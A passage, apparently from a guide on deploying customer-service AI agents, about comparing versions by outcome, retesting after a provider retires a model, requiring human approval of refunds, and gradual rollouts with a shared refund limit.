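Here *x* is a request and *g* is the outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. The measure ignores changes within an outcome, so a refund that changes from $40 to $90 doesn't count unless the shop includes the amount in the outcome. The outcomes of an agent with a live model also vary between runs. If two runs of the old version differ on 6% of tickets, and the old and new versions differ on 7%, the update has probably changed little. Reviewers can start with the tickets whose outcomes differ.

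Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Song treats a forced move to a new model as a release and runs the full set of tests, even though no code changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter and calls for suspending the agent as soon as the provider's version changes, until it has passed its tests again. Suspension is hard to justify for a shop whose provider announced the change months ahead, since the shop can test the new model while the old one is still running. If the shop discovers a change only afterwards, it can lower the limit for automatic refunds from $100 to zero, so that a person must approve every refund until the tests have passed.

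A gradual release limits the damage from anything the tests miss. If the agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and the new version receives 5% of them, it handles 100 a day. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% takes about 360 tickets if the old rate is known, so it would take four days. Each ticket should stay with one version throughout, and both versions must use the same running total of refunds, or a customer could receive $100 from each without approval.
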